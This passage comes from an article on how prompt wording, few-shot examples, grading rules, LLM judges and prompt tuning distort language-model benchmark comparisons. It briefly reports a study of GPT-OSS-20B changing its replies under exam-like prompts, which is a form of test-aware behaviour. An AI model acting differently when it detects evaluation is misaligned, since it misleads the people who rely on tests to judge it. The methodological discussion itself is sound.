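Ultra reached 90 per cent by combining two methods that scored 84 and 85 per cent separately, which implies that each was much better than the other on the questions it was used for. Voting beat the immediate answer by 6 per cent of the whole exam where the chains agreed, and the immediate answer beat voting by 5 per cent of the exam where they disagreed. GPT-4 gained nothing from the switch, perhaps because its votes were about as reliable as its immediate answers even when the chains disagreed.

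Google was open about the procedure, and it was fair to tune the threshold for both models. But Google also invented the procedure, presumably while working on its own model, and nobody searched as hard for a method that suited GPT-4. The 90 per cent score is good evidence of what Ultra could reach with 32 attempts at reasoning per question. The first two rows were more relevant to a customer who expected one answer per question.

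The report's GSM8K comparison was mismatched too, like the one on MMLU. Ultra's 94.4 per cent came from a vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's 92.0 came from a five-shot prompt and additional training. The report doesn't show a GPT-4 score with the same vote beside it.

### What did Claude 2.1's 27 per cent measure?

The month before the Gemini announcement, Anthropic released Claude 2.1, which could take in about 500 pages of text at once. One way to test such a model is to hide a sentence in a long document and ask a question that only this sentence answers. Claude 2.1 scored 27 per cent on one such test. When Anthropic made the model's reply begin with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose to 98 per cent (Willison, 2023).

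Those words contain no information about the hidden sentence, so the model must already have been able to find it in nearly every case, and the 27 per cent score did not measure that ability. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, the model tended not to answer based on a single sentence, especially one that looked out of place. This fits SiliconANGLE's (2023) report at the release that the new version was much more likely to decline to answer and made half as many false statements. The low score was partly a side effect of caution that users might want.

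The score of 98 per cent isn't a complete measure of retrieval either, because the added words presuppose that the document contains a relevant sentence. In this test it always did, but a lawyer searching a contract may not know whether it has a clause on refunds. To see whether the prompt helps her, an evaluator would have to include documents without the answer and count how often the model offers an irrelevant sentence.

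Adding one sentence to a prompt can still have a large effect, though the reasons vary. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models used tools to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a given decision. They often included one feature too many. An instruction to remove any feature that the decision didn't depend on raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 58 to 75 per cent and that of Flash-Lite, a small Google model, from 16 to 43. Unlike Anthropic's sentence, this one describes a step of the solution, so some of the gain comes from help with the method.

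In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 50 per cent, less than the smaller Haiku, for a more trivial reason. In 55 of its 120 attempts, it twice wrote out its reasoning where the software required a single command, and the software then recorded an empty answer. If the 50 per cent covers all 120 attempts, the model solved about nine in ten of the others. Those may have been easier, but the score is weak evidence on whether Sonnet is worse than Haiku at the task itself.

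### Choosing the examples

Whether an evaluator should include worked examples in the prompt depends on the purpose of the comparison. If it concerns ordinary use, the prompt should include examples only if users would supply them, and few do. If it concerns the most a model can do, the evaluator should try each model with and without examples. For ranking reasoning models, the safer default is to leave out examples and describe the answer format clearly, then run the test again with examples to see whether the ranking changes.

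The gains from adding examples tend to level off early. Min and colleagues saw a clear gain with four examples and little more after eight. *ThinkLog* (2026), which has models write logging statements for software, reports 20.3 per cent accuracy with one example, 21.4 with three and 21.8 with five. Adding examples can help for longer when they include written solutions. On MultiArith, the GPT-3 model scored 84.8 per cent with two such examples and 93.0 with eight, whereas going from two to eight examples with only answers barely changed its score. The examples in the fruit puzzle had to explain the task, which is a reason to test larger numbers of examples when a task is unfamiliar.

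The examples should come from the same source as the test questions and use the same answer format, since unrelated text and mismatched formats both lowered scores. Many benchmarks have a separate training set that can serve as the pool. Drawing examples from it at random, and repeating the test with several draws, shows how much the score depends on the choice. (Software can also pick examples automatically, but that is a form of tuning and uses up part of the elicitation budget.)

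Four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so testing every order soon becomes impractical. Evaluators can guard against a lucky order by running each model with the same few random orders and reporting both the average and the spread. Order may matter less when the examples contain reasoning. Kojima and colleagues cite an earlier finding that suggests this, and they used a single fixed order themselves.

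The most obvious form of leakage from the test is an example that is identical or nearly identical to a test question. To keep test questions out of its training data, DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words with a question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. An evaluator can run the same check between the example pool and the test. The filter misses rewordings, as DeepSeek admits, so it is worth reading the closest matches by hand. Choosing the number and order of examples by their test scores is also leakage, so the evaluator should choose them on the tuning questions, as Google did with its threshold.

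Careful selection can't help if the model saw similar material in training. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Google's Ultra model scored 87.8 per cent with ten examples, against 95.3 for GPT-4. Google then trained Ultra for a hundred more steps on web pages that corresponded to the benchmark's training set. With one example each, Ultra then scored 96.0 and GPT-4 scored 92.3. Google responded by adding tests the models were less likely to have seen, some newly released and others it had written without using web sources.

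## Checking the grader before blaming the prompt

A prompt affects the format of a reply as well as its content, so an evaluator should check that the grading software marked the replies correctly before concluding that a model is sensitive to wording.

Suppose a question asks which of four materials conducts electricity best, and the right option is B, copper. The extraction rule searches for the words "The answer is" followed directly by a letter. All four replies below choose copper, but only the first is scored as correct.

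| Reply | What the rule finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Metals conduct well. The answer is B. | B | right |
| Metals conduct well. Answer: B | nothing | wrong |
| The answer is copper. | nothing | wrong |
| The answer is option B. | nothing | wrong |

A model might choose the right option on 80 of 100 such questions whatever the prompt. With a prompt that tells it to end with "The answer is" and a letter, it scores 80. With a prompt that only asks which option is correct, it phrases 25 of its right answers in ways the grader misses, and it scores 55. The tester sees a 25-point difference between the prompts that comes entirely from the grading.

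Fallback rules for replies that the grader fails to parse can make errors harder to notice. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, and *ABCD* (2026) describes a fallback in its grading code that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. The code could read "B, I think" as option I, and the log would then show a wrong answer instead of a missing one.

### Four checks, in order

The first check is to read a sample of the replies the software marked wrong, since the cause is often obvious. In the *ABCD* tests, two DeepSeek models had left out spaces that the extraction rule needed. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a rule for multilingual mathematics questions that treats a full stop in a number as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. Germans use the full stop to separate thousands, so this rule would turn 1.000, meaning one thousand, into 1. Some replies marked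 right are worth reading too, because software can extract an answer the model didn't give.

Next, the evaluator should count the unreadable replies separately for each model and each prompt. The main extraction rule in *ABCD* worked on over 95 per cent of replies from most models but on only 70 to 80 per cent of replies from the two DeepSeek models.

Testers also treat unreadable replies differently. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts them as wrong, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, and *ABCD* substitutes a random answer if every rule fails. If a model gives 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 unreadable replies to four-option questions, these methods produce scores of 60, 75 and about 65 per cent. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* justifies leaving unreadable replies out by saying they are genuine failures of the model, such as contradictory answers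 or endless repetition, but that seems a better reason to count them as wrong.

The third check is to grade all the replies again by a second method, often a judge, which is a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based grading with a judge's labels for 36 open models on 15 tasks. People who marked 3,212 of the replies agreed with the judge 97.5 per cent of the time. The table shows how much some models' scores differed between the rules and the judge, and how their average rank among the 36 changed.

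| Model and type of task | Change from unreadable replies | Change from errors after extraction | Total change in score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 | down 13 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | down 18 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 | down 2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | up 6 |

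Counting unreadable replies would have exposed the problem with Llama but not the one with Qwen. The software extracted something from nearly all of Qwen's multiple-choice replies but then failed to match it with the correct answer, as would happen if it compared "B. Copper" with "B". Regrading only the unreadable replies isn't enough either. On multiple-choice tasks, the rules agreed with the labels 88.8 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 90.5 per cent when a small trained grader handled the unreadable replies, and to 97.7 per cent when it handled every reply. All the models got the same format instruction, so identical prompts did not make the grading fair.

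When two grading methods disagree, a sample of human marks shows which to trust. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) collected 1,200 such marks to compare extraction rules with a judge.

The last check is to report format errors separately from wrong answers. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* sorts replies into correct answers, wrong answers, replies with no readable answer, and runs that crashed or timed out. Replies with no readable answer matter to a company whose software must read them automatically, but not to someone comparing models' knowledge of chemistry, who should judge prompts by the share of answers that are correct, whatever their format.

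### How large format effects once looked

Much of the worry about prompt wording goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which tested models such as Llama 2 and Falcon on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly chosen formats for each. The formats differed only in details such as capitals, spaces, punctuation after labels and the numbering of options. The median gap between a task's best and worst format was 7.5 points, but several tasks had gaps of more than 70. A wider search of 320 formats found a gap of 87.6 points on one task for Llama-2-70B.

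Those figures come from the probability method, which needs no written reply, so extraction errors can't explain them. Sclar and colleagues also graded written replies by checking whether they began with the exact answer. The median gap then grew to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Formats with low accuracy tended to produce fewer replies that matched any valid option, right or wrong. For the Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of matching replies was above 0.9. Many of the lost points therefore came from replies the software couldn't recognise, although some of those models may really have failed to do the task.

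The paper's examples for both grading methods include a task about stereotypes in short passages. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on this task from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent by the probability method, but lowered it from 61.2 to 33.2 per cent when the software matched written replies. If both results come from the same model, as they seem to, the better format depended on the grading method.

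### Flaw or artifact?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether grading causes the apparent prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They graded the results both with conventional rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge.

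For each pair of templates, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ARC's harder questions, the average correlation for the four open models rose from 0.31 (0.30 in the paper's table) with rules to 0.92 with the judge. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 could mean that two in five pairs of templates still differ by such a swap.

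| Benchmark | Models compared | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the first three in the table, the rule-based method compared the probabilities of the answer letters, so switching to the judge also meant switching from probabilities to written replies. One template tells the model to write "I have chosen option" and a letter. A model that obeys will begin with "I", so software that compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first word is comparing four unlikely options. The improvement on ARC is therefore strong evidence against scoring chat models this way with varied templates, but it doesn't show how much a better text extraction rule would have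 helped.

On MATH, the rules recognised equivalent expressions, and they gave rankings as stable as the judge's. A judge is therefore not always necessary.

The remaining instability on GPQA Diamond could mean that templates really affect hard questions, or just that the four models' scores were close together. Three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and their marks suggest that at least some answers did change. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73 per cent of questions across the six benchmarks, but on only 52 per cent of those from GPQA Diamond. As with "Please" and "I order you", such changes can largely cancel out in an average.

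### Rewording the judge's prompt

Using a judge adds another prompt to the test. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC with a second judge, but they didn't vary the judge's instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each judge prompt and tested them with five judge models on 12 datasets.

When a judge graded the same replies repeatedly with an unchanged prompt, agreement between its scores was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt was reworded, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's headline figure, although its table of averages gives 0.40.

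Rewording also changed which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5. For correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading test, models changed rank in 43.3 per cent of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one dialogue task, the order was the same for every wording.

This shows that replacing rules with a judge can move the sensitivity from the tested model's prompt to the judge's. Hua and colleagues' stable rankings may still be real, because their judges did a different task. Theirs gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply matched a known answer. The SQuAD judges also had a known answer, but they rated correctness from 1 to 5, which required a judgment about how much to deduct for a small omission.

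The rewordings weren't perfectly equivalent, either. In one, a rating of 2 means "Mostly incorrect: major omissions or contradictions", while in another it means only "Mostly incorrect". People who compared the versions rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. The rankings also used only 100 samples per task, averaged over three sets, and the paper doesn't report how often the order changed when the judge's prompt stayed the same. If the four models were nearly tied, small random changes could account for some of the 43.3 per cent.

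Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the effect of rewording the grading prompt from such random changes. Each of 25 judges graded every item twice with each of two wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after they subtracted the judges' ordinary inconsistency. The loss was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times the next largest. Judges were more consistent when deciding whether a statement was true or which of two texts was better.

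Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers. That error made every judge look more sensitive to wording than it was.

The effect of a judge prompt may also depend on which model is being graded. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the format of the judge's prompt moved scores by more than five points for one combination of judge and tested model. For a second combination, the effect differed in size and, on hard questions, in direction. Using the same judge prompt for every model is therefore necessary for a fair comparison, but not sufficient.

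When the correct answers are known, the safest way to use a judge model is to have it mark, yes or no, whether each reply matches the correct answer. An evaluator can then repeat the grading with a reworded judge prompt and have people grade the replies on which the two verdicts differ. Subasic and colleagues suggest combining the verdicts from several wordings, which brought ratings closer to human ones. Their best method kept only the cases where more than half of the wordings produced the same verdict, so some of the improvement may come from dropping hard cases.

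### Exam-like wording and GPT-OSS-20B

A prompt can also improve the form of a reply without improving its substance. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared exam-like and casual prompts on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. On mathematics problems, the exam-like prompts asked for written steps, while the casual ones asked for just the answer. The exam-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters and raised accuracy by 2 points at medium reasoning effort and 12 at high effort. With 50 runs per prompt, a 12-point gain is six answers, and its standard error could be as large as 10 points.

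In another test, the model had to repair 19 short pieces of code and put each repair in a marked block, with no text outside it. At high effort, exam-like wording raised the share of replies in this format by 26 percentage points, or five replies. A grader that checked only the format would have shown a large gain, but the share of replies that passed a check of the repair itself didn't change. That check searched for expected patterns and didn't run the code, so it could have missed a real improvement.

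In the citation test, the marking rule changed along with the prompt, and neither prompt's score measured whether the model could find real papers. The exam-like prompt demanded exactly three DOIs, the identifiers of published papers, and the model complied in 35 per cent of replies at medium effort and 25 per cent at high effort. Under the casual prompt, the model could admit uncertainty and give no DOIs, and it scored 100 per cent. About three quarters of those replies contained no DOI.

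### How much sensitivity remains

Most of the variation between templates on ARC disappeared when Hua and colleagues graded replies with a judge instead of rules. The four open models' scores had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.1 points across the 12 templates, whereas Gemma-2's had been 28 points with rules. Such small deviations suggest a gap of roughly two to four points between the best and worst templates. Some of the remaining variation came from the grader. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own replies and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

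The judge also reduced the deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer models don't fully explain the improvement. Grading probably inflated many of the early estimates, though Hua and colleagues didn't rerun Sclar's tasks.

When the grading is sound, ordinary rewordings of a clear question seem to change the average score by a few points, and perhaps by more on hard questions. A gap of 20 points between two such wordings is a reason to reread the replies. But a change of wording could still reverse a lead of one or two points between models.

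These limits don't apply to prompts that change how a model works on the problem. The 12 ARC templates reworded the instructions and relabelled the options, but none asked for written reasoning or repeated the question. The gain from "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith remained when Kojima and colleagues changed how they extracted the final answer, so better grading would not have removed it.

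## Choosing prompts: one for all, many, or tuned for each model

Even when the grading is sound, rewording a prompt can reverse a small lead, so the choice of prompts partly determines which model ranks first. The table lists four ways to choose prompts and what each requires for a benchmark of 600 questions. Fine-tuning, in the last row, means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task.

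| Protocol | Procedure | Cost per model | Claim it supports | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | Give every model the same prompt, chosen before anyone sees scores | 600 replies | Which model does better with this prompt | The prompt happens to suit one model |
| A sample of prompts | Give every model the same 20 prompts and report the average and spread | 12,000 replies, or far fewer with statistical estimates | How models do over a range of prompts, such as those users write | The sample doesn't resemble the prompts that matter |
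| A tuned prompt for each model | Search for a good prompt for each model within an equal elicitation budget, then test it on new questions | 2,200 replies, if the search tries 16 prompts on 100 questions | The best each model does within that budget | The search method suits one model, or the evaluator reports scores from the search itself |
| Equal fine-tuning | Train every model on the same examples of the task, then test it | 600 replies and a training run | How well each model does after adapting to the task | The training data are unsuitable, or the developer doesn't allow fine-tuning |

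### Why identical wording can be unequal treatment

Using the same prompt for every model can still be unfair, because some models have had more practice than others with the format of the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) demonstrated this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by changing the format of two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag.

In the usual format for these two benchmarks, the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt. Tested this way, models trained after November 2023 did no better than older models trained with the same amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then listed the four options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does. The newer models now had a large lead, similar to their seven-point lead on MMLU itself.

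The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so better knowledge of science can't explain why the lead appeared. The newer models had probably practised more on multiple-choice questions. Around that time, developers had started to add question-and-answer material to their training data and to select other data by its effect on benchmark scores. Although each test used the same prompts for all models, a tester who ran only the multiple-choice version would have mistaken the newer models' familiarity with the format for better knowledge of science.

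There is still a case for fixed prompts. HELM, a Stanford framework for public leaderboards, deliberately uses simple, generic prompts. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports that HELM's creators wanted to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing special wording is a weakness in the model, so the argument supports fixed prompts mainly for comparing how models perform in ordinary use.

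### What a fixed prompt leaves to chance

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how often small changes to a prompt alter the ranking of models. They edited benchmark questions in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. They introduced typos, split words, put five quotation marks or line breaks at each end, added a persona, or paraphrased the question. They then ranked six open models, three Qwen and three Llama, before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63 per cent of cases.

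That figure counts every change of order, including swaps between models that were nearly tied, while rank correlations measure how big the changes were. When the researchers split words or added spaces around punctuation in prompts without solved examples, the correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.87 to 0.91. With six models, one swap of neighbours gives 0.94 and two separate swaps give 0.89, so these rankings typically differed by one or two swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings more, giving correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, roughly what results when one model falls three places.

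Some of the reordering may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each test only once. Some of the changes are also harsher than any a tester would choose. The default typo setting, for instance, gives every word an even chance of being a target. The 63 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often two careful testers would disagree. The results for line breaks and quotation marks are more worrying, because testers can add these to a template by accident.

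Newer commercial models were also sensitive to prompt changes, though to different ones. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 5.7 points and Claude's by only 0.4. A tester who used GPT-5's worst paraphrases would therefore have shifted the gap by at least five points in Claude's favour. Written reasoning gave little protection, reducing Claude's average loss from typos and similar changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

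The study also estimates how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from wording. It records each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then splits the variance of these numbers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance within questions comes from wordings that change whether an answer is right. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model gets one right with every wording and the other with half of them. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.125 lies within questions, so wording accounts for two thirds. The share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because the effect of wording can't be separated from randomness in the replies with single runs. A share of half doesn't mean that prompts cause half of the gap between two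 models, because rewording can change many of a model's individual answers and leave its average the same.

The prompts discussed so far hurt or helped by accident. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, examined how far someone could move a ranking on purpose. They tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search, sort or compare texts. Many accept a short instruction along with the text. The researchers ran six small open models on 11 datasets, with about 40 instructions for each.

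The model bge-small ranked last with the default instructions, but first when it was given its best instructions and the other models were given their worst. Any of the six models could be put in first place this way. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper limit on manipulation, since developers on a public leaderboard don't control their rivals' prompts. In a milder test, they gave bge-large, a larger model from the same family, its best instructions and left the others with their defaults. It rose from fifth place to third.

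The milder result could happen without any intent to cheat. The leaderboard lets developers specify instructions for their own models, and they naturally submit the ones that worked best. Consistent with this, most models' published scores were above their median score across the instructions in the study. The models studied have at most 0.6 billion parameters and don't generate replies, so the effect may be larger or smaller for chat models.

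### Testing with many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed replacing the single prompt with a large collection of prompts. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks using many paraphrases of each instruction, for a total of about 6.5 million test instances. Different paraphrases gave very different scores and changed how the models compared with each other.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different readers. For a developer who wants to know how robust a model is, they suggest its average score over a large collection of prompts. For someone building a product, who will settle on one prompt, they suggest comparing models using each model's best prompt.

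A model's average score depends on the mix of prompts in the collection. The invented model A leads B by two points with plain prompts, and B leads A by five with doubled ones. Their averages are equal when two sevenths of the prompts (about 29 per cent) are doubled. A ranks first below that share, and B above it. The evaluator therefore needs a reason for the mix. For ordinary use, the best reason is that the prompts come from real users.

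Paraphrases written by a language model are easier to obtain, but they may be cleaner than what people type. In the *Brittlebench* tests, paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered scores by less than a point for most of the open models and sometimes raised them, perhaps because the rewriting made the language more standard. The worst of the typos and other word-level changes lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points. Using only such paraphrases could therefore make models look more consistent than they would be with people who type carelessly.

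### Estimating a hundred scores from a few tests

Using many prompts takes much more compute. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing one model with 100 templates takes about 1.4 million replies. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates all 100 scores from a small fraction of those replies.

One model's results can be arranged in a table with a row for each template and a column for each question. Each cell is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and a template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval tests only a few cells, spread so that every template and every question gets about the same number of tests. Averaging only the tested cells in each row would be unreliable, because some templates might have been tested on easier questions than others.

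Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different questions, and PromptEval borrows their solution. It gives each template a number θ for how well it works, and each question a number β for how hard it is. The estimated chance of a correct answer is then:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

For a template with θ = 1, this gives a 73 per cent chance of a correct answer on a question with β = 0 and 27 per cent on a harder one with β = 2. For a weaker template with θ = 0, the chances are 50 and 12 per cent. If the better template were tested only on the hard question and the weaker one only on the easy question, the raw results would probably favour the weaker template. The method can correct for this by using results from the other templates to estimate how hard each question is.

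Software finds the values of θ and β that best fit the known cells, then uses the formula to predict the rest. A template's estimated score combines its real results with these predictions. More elaborate versions also use features of the templates, such as line breaks or colons, so results for one template help estimate scores for similar ones.

Sorting the 100 estimates shows how the model's score is distributed over the templates. Maia Polo and colleagues take the median as typical performance. They read the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as a guide to what users without that skill would get. On MMLU, they could estimate these figures accurately from about 28,000 replies, the equivalent of two ordinary runs. Estimating the median takes fewer replies than estimating the extremes.

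The formula assumes that a better template raises the model's chance of success on every question. It can't represent a template that helps with long questions and hurts with short ones, though such effects may partly cancel in the average. The percentiles also describe only the templates in the collection. If an evaluator generates them by varying colons and line breaks, the 5th percentile is weak evidence of how the model handles a vague request from a user.

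Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Each model's average score over the 57 subjects changed relatively little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. This is compatible with the 63 per cent in *Brittlebench*, because that figure counts a change anywhere in the ranking, and here one model was well ahead. Scores on single subjects were less stable, typically differing by about 10 points between a model's best and worst templates. Templates that suited one model didn't generally suit the others. A few other prompts may therefore be enough to check a clear leader on a long benchmark, but a ranking based on a few hundred law questions needs a proper sample of prompts.

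### Tuning a prompt for each model

Averages over many prompts are of little use to someone who wants to know the best a model can do. The alternative is to search for a good prompt for each model separately. Aali and colleagues did this by combining HELM with DSPy, a tool that treats the instructions and examples in a prompt as parts that software can adjust. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five prompting methods:

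- HELM's usual prompt, without solved examples or a request for reasoning
- the same instruction in DSPy's layout
- that layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning
- a request for reasoning and up to three solved examples, chosen by trying 16 random combinations
- a request for reasoning with both examples and instructions chosen by a guided search of 13 trials

Average scores were about 6 points higher with the best method for each model than with HELM's usual prompt. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows one of these changes, on MMLU-Pro, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

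| Method | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | 77.1% ± 3.1 | 76.3% ± 2.7 | o3 Mini by 0.8 |
| DSPy's layout | 78.4% ± 3.1 | 77.7% ± 2.7 | o3 Mini by 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 76.2% ± 3.1 | 79.7% ± 2.5 | Claude by 3.5 |
| Reasoning and chosen examples | 76.5% ± 3.1 | 80.1% ± 2.5 | Claude by 3.6 |
| Reasoning, chosen examples and instructions | 76.1% ± 3.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | Claude by 4.5 |

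With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini leads by 77.1 to 76.3 per cent. With each model's best method, it trails by 78.4 to 80.6. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the results don't settle which model is better on this benchmark. (Overlap doesn't show that the models are equal either, especially as both answered the same questions.)

The order seems to have changed because HELM's prompt was the same for both models, but only o3 Mini, a reasoning model, reasoned when given it. The study ran Claude without its reasoning mode, so Claude wrote out its working only when the prompt asked for it. The effect is much clearer on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations. Claude scored 21.0 per cent with HELM's prompt, 13 points behind o3 Mini. When the prompt asked for reasoning, Claude scored 35.3 per cent, a rise far too large to be due to chance, while o3 Mini stayed at about 34.

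Asking models to reason produced most of the gain. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the score rose from 60.5 per cent with HELM's prompt to 61.4 with DSPy's layout and 66.2 with reasoning. Searching for examples and instructions raised it only to 66.3. The searches added over 1,700 tokens to HELM's prompt on average, while the request for reasoning added 164. An evaluator with little time should make sure that every model can reason before running a search. The study limited replies to under 200 tokens, so it probably understates the gain that longer reasoning could bring.

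### What counts as an equal budget

Aali and colleagues gave every model the same number of trials and the same tuning data. They report that even the most expensive search cost less than ten dollars, so for benchmarks like these, researchers have little excuse for tuning prompts only for their own model. However, the same number of trials may help some models more than others.

For example, the search for solved examples keeps questions that the model answered correctly. A weaker model has fewer correct answers to draw on, and its explanations may be worse. Staff time is even harder to equalise. A developer who has worked with one model for a year knows which instructions it tends to ignore, and counting trials doesn't measure that knowledge.

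The search method can also change which model scores higher. On MMLU-Pro, the guided search put Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.6 points ahead of GPT-4o (75.3 per cent to 68.7). When Aali and colleagues then tried a different optimiser, GEPA, Gemini trailed by 3.7 points (69.5 to 73.2). An evaluator who tunes prompts automatically still has to choose an optimiser, and it is safer to try two.

A search also needs enough questions to tell good prompts from bad ones. For MMLU-Pro, the study used only 35 questions to compare candidate prompts. A score on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so the search could easily choose a poor prompt that scored well by luck. This may be why the guided search lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU-Pro score from 64.7 to 56.5 per cent. The researchers ran each search only once, so they can't say how often such failures happen.

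### The best of 16 equally good prompts

Luck in the search also makes the winning score too high. Suppose a model would get exactly 50 per cent with any of 16 prompts if the test were endless. On a test of 600 questions, each prompt's score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) = 0.0204, or about 2 points.

Some prompts will score 48 by luck and others 52. A single prompt's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but an evaluator who runs all 16 prompts and reports the highest score will nearly always report a lucky one. On average, the highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 2.04 points, the reported score will be about 1.77 × 2.04 = 3.6 points too high, even though no prompt is better than any other.

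That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but all 16 prompts are tested on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy for the model, all 16 scores rise together. This shared luck doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, so the selection bias comes only from luck that differs between prompts. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r).

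| Prompts tried | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if their correlation is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 16 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |

If a developer tries 16 prompts on its own model and one on a rival, the bias from picking the best score can alone produce a lead of two to four points. Trying 16 on each model removes most of this bias from the comparison, though both scores are still too high. Some may remain because a model whose answers change more with the wording has less correlated scores across prompts, so luck raises its best score more.

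An evaluator can remove the bias by reporting the winning prompt's score on held-out questions, which weren't used in the search. In the example, the winning prompt scores about 53.6 per cent on the search questions. Its luck on those questions doesn't affect the held-out ones, so its expected score there is 50 per cent, its true accuracy. If one prompt really is better, that part of its advantage carries over. This works only if the evaluator doesn't resume the search after seeing the held-out score, because the choice of prompt would then depend on those questions too.

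Setting questions aside for the prompt search makes the reported score less precise. If the evaluator uses 450 of the 600 questions for the search and the other 150 for the final score, the standard error of that score doubles to about 4 points. Where a benchmark has a separate training set, the evaluator can search on that and use the whole test set for the final score, as Aali and colleagues did.

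The searches didn't use the test questions, but the study then chose each model's best method by its test score, which let a little of the bias back into the headline comparison. Choosing the best of five equally good methods on 1,000 questions could raise the score by up to about 1.5 points. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini's five scores range from 76.1 to 78.4 per cent, a spread that luck could easily produce, so its best score is probably a little high. Comparing the models within each row of the table is safer, because both get the same method. The embedding study also picked the best of about 40 instructions by their test scores, so some of the movement it found is due to luck.

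### Training every model before the test

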